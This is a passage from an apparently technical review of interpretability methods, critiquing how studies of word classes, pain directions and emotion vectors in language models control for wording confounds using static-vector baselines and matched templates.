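Sampling error can look like an interaction, because any random difference between a word's noun and verb averages ends up in $\gamma$. To cancel this error, the study split the sentences into two halves, estimated each part separately from each half, and measured the part's size by the inner product of the two estimates, much like the noise-corrected distances described earlier. In simulations with no interaction, this method found one about 5% of the time, which is the expected error rate for a 95% confidence interval.

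The influence of preceding words is harder to exclude. *Walk* as a noun may often follow *long*, while other nouns follow different words, and attention could copy some of that difference into the word's vector. The study estimated this effect by predicting each word's hidden state from that of the preceding token, using a linear map fitted to other words. At the last layer, these predictions accounted for 8–21% of the interaction. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network changed the result by at most 3 percentage points. Most of the interaction therefore seems to depend on how the model processes the word together with its context.

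An interaction isn't necessarily conceptual, though. Some forms have quite different meanings as a noun and as a verb, and the model may be separating those meanings as well as the grammatical classes. Small networks trained on an artificial language developed a slight interaction even when the language contained none, with a median share of 0.0056 in the widest networks. That is far below the shares in the language models, but it shows that some interaction can come from the architecture.

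This design almost eliminates the correlation between wording and class in RSA, because the static distance between two different words is the same whether both are used as nouns, both as verbs, or one as each. If the researcher leaves out the 78 pairs that compare a word with itself, the class matrix has a correlation of exactly zero with every surface matrix computed from the words alone, including those based on GloVe, layer 0 and spelling. The result therefore doesn't depend on choosing the right control.

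However, the class matrix detects mainly the shared part $\beta$. The interaction points in different directions for different words, so on average it doesn't bring nouns closer to one another. But the interaction still contains information about class. A probe trained after the shared class direction was removed could distinguish the noun and verb uses of the same word with 94% accuracy in Pythia 1.4B, where chance is 50%. For subjects and objects, accuracy was 84%. An RSA score with the class matrix would miss most of this information.

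### Artificial languages with known classes

Researchers have to estimate which words belong together in a natural language, but they know the classes exactly in an artificial one. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three artificial languages and used RSA to follow how the models' representations changed.

In the first language, each input has an ID number that occurs only once, a shade such as dark red, and a shape such as small circle. The model must predict a label such as "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, and there are 800 examples. Each entry in the semantic matrix is the number of attributes two examples share (0, 1 or 2). In the output-label matrix, the entry is 1 for pairs with the same label and 0 otherwise.

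Theory predicts that long training on such data will place all labels equally far apart, so that a red circle is no closer to a red square than to a blue star. The models moved towards this arrangement over 10,000 passes through the data. Their correlation with the semantic matrix rose early, to nearly 1 in some models, and then fell, while their correlation with the label matrix kept rising. Larger models showed both changes more strongly, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the early semantic structure.

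With 100 examples per label, the semantic and label matrices correlate at about 0.71, so a model that encoded only the label would still score about 0.71 on the semantic matrix. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels, for which the label matrix is constant. The semantic correlation still rose early and fell later, so labels alone cannot explain the pattern.

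Shared words remain a possible cause in the first language. Each attribute has three variants, so if they are equally common, two red examples have the same shade a third of the time. Dark red and light red also occur with the same labels, so a table of co-occurrence counts would place them together. Zhao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a model that adds up word vectors and ignores their order. In a simplified version of this model, the first training step changes the representations of the labels roughly in proportion to

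$$W\,(I+m\,B^\top B),$$

where $m$ is the number of examples per label, $B^\top B$ counts the attributes that two labels share, and $W$ only subtracts the average over labels. With 100 examples per label, the shared attributes dominate this step. The early match with the semantic matrix therefore doesn't require the model to combine words in context.

The third language is a better test of that. Its inputs are sequences with a tree structure marked by brackets, and the tree determines which earlier word the class of the correct answer depends on. All the earlier words have random classes, so two inputs can share many words without sharing the relevant class. Here too, the match with the semantic matrix rose sharply early in training, then weakened without disappearing. Models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the match than wider ones.

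These results show that a score can depend on the training stage and layer at which the researcher measures it. In the first language, semantic structure could persist in earlier layers after the last layer had come to reflect mainly the labels. The results don't imply that conceptual structure also fades in large language models, which are trained on most of their text only about once.

### Sentences about pain

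Two recent studies of emotion and pain show that carefully designed test sentences can still leave wording tied to the concept. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction representing pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger," and 100 control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless sensations and neutral subjects. They calculated the pain direction by subtracting the average hidden state for the control sentences from the average for the pain sentences.

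They claim that this direction is distinct from fear and general negativity, and that it responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. They define pain by its function and leave open whether the models can suffer.

Barenholtz built the same direction from averaged static vectors, which separated pain from the controls almost as well as the weakest language models did (see the section on surface baselines). If the scores in both groups are normally distributed, the static vectors' AUC of 0.85–0.88 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the static score and the pain category. Wording and concept were therefore substantially correlated in these sentences.

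| Test | Averaged static vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pain against controls, natural sentences (AUC) | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain against controls, fixed template (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Pain against intense positive experiences (AUC) | 0.66–0.71 | separate in every model |
| Cosine with negative emotion, both measured from neutral sentences | 0.71–0.76 | 0.77 |
| Cosine with sadness | 0.10–0.19 | 0.38 |

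The fixed template was an attempt to control wording by matching verbs and sentence lengths and changing only one or two key words between categories. But this puts the whole difference between categories into those key words, where it can be detected from static vectors. Matching the rest of the sentence helps only if the key words also occur equally often in every category.

Another control described injuries that cause no pain. On a scale where pain sentences average about 0.7 and controls about −0.7, these sentences scored between −0.4 and 0.3 with the language models and between −0.67 and −0.07 with static vectors. Static vectors therefore also separated them well from pain sentences. The sentences state explicitly that the person feels no pain, so their wording changes along with their meaning.

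The language models were clearly better than static vectors at separating pain from excitement, and their pain direction had more in common with sadness. In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own static baseline and obtained nearly the same separation, with AUCs of 0.84–0.88. They argue that a baseline should also reproduce the direction's other properties. The directions from the template and the natural sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.61 in the language models, compared with 0.14–0.30 for static vectors.

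The language models differed most from the static vectors on 420 conversations in which someone mistreated the model, a user was suffering, or neither happened. In the language models, mistreatment scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than a user's suffering did. In the four sets of static vectors, this difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

This contrast was also confounded by wording, because the mistreatment always addressed the model as *you*, while the suffering users wrote about themselves. To control for this, Tagliabue and colleagues added 60 kind messages addressed to the model. These scored −0.03, compared with 0.43 for mistreatment and −0.35 for neutral conversations. Direct address may therefore account for about 40% of the gap between those two.

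Tagliabue and colleagues also reversed the target of the insults, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot." This is close to a role reversal with identical words. The score fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the kind of insult, and lost about half of its rise above neutral conversations, so the target evidently matters. But the remaining half could still come from the insulting words. Some of the drop could have a different cause, since a user who insults himself may seem to be suffering, which lowers the score. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the hidden state just before the model's reply, so the direction could represent the pain of whoever speaks next and not specifically the model's own.

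### Stories that never name the emotion

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics and told it never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the hidden states over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They interpret these vectors as emotion concepts that apply across many contexts and influence the model's behaviour, but don't claim that the model feels anything.

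Banning the word *desperate* from a story still leaves the other words used to describe desperate situations. In one story, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. The words for these events often occur near *desperate* in other texts, so their static vectors can reveal the emotion.

The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 12 emotions under the same instruction. On topics left out of training, averaged static vectors separated each emotion from the others with an average AUC of 0.84–0.88. They identified the correct emotion out of 12 in 41–51% of stories, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. A direction built only from the static vectors of the emotion names still reached an AUC of 0.75–0.80.

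The same was true of text not written to avoid emotion words. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, static vectors reached an AUC of 0.79–0.82. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered this by only about 0.01.

These results show that the ban fails as a control for wording, but they don't show how much better Claude does, because nobody has compared it with static vectors on the same stories. A researcher can avoid this uncertainty by running the static baseline before the experiment. If the baseline separates the categories well, the sentences need revising. The check should include a trained classifier as well as the correlation between matrices, because a classifier can find differences that the distances miss.

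This baseline also can't explain the steering experiments. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely. This is evidence that the model uses these directions, whatever statistics it learned them from.

### Changing a number and little else

Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a test that comes much closer to separating wording from concept. They used templates such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied the number from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion vectors' activations changed with the dose, although almost every word stayed the same. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors can't address these graded scenarios. Barenholtz considers these scenarios, along with steering, the most likely source of evidence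 about the model itself.

With only one template, the number's own vector could still be a clue, because large numbers may occur more often in alarming texts. This clue can be removed by using the same numbers in a second template of the same length, such as one that describes how many dollars someone has just won. A larger number should then increase fear in the first template and happiness in the second. Because only the number changes within each template, the averaged static vectors change identically in both. Any difference in how the model's representations change must therefore come from how the model combines the number with its context.
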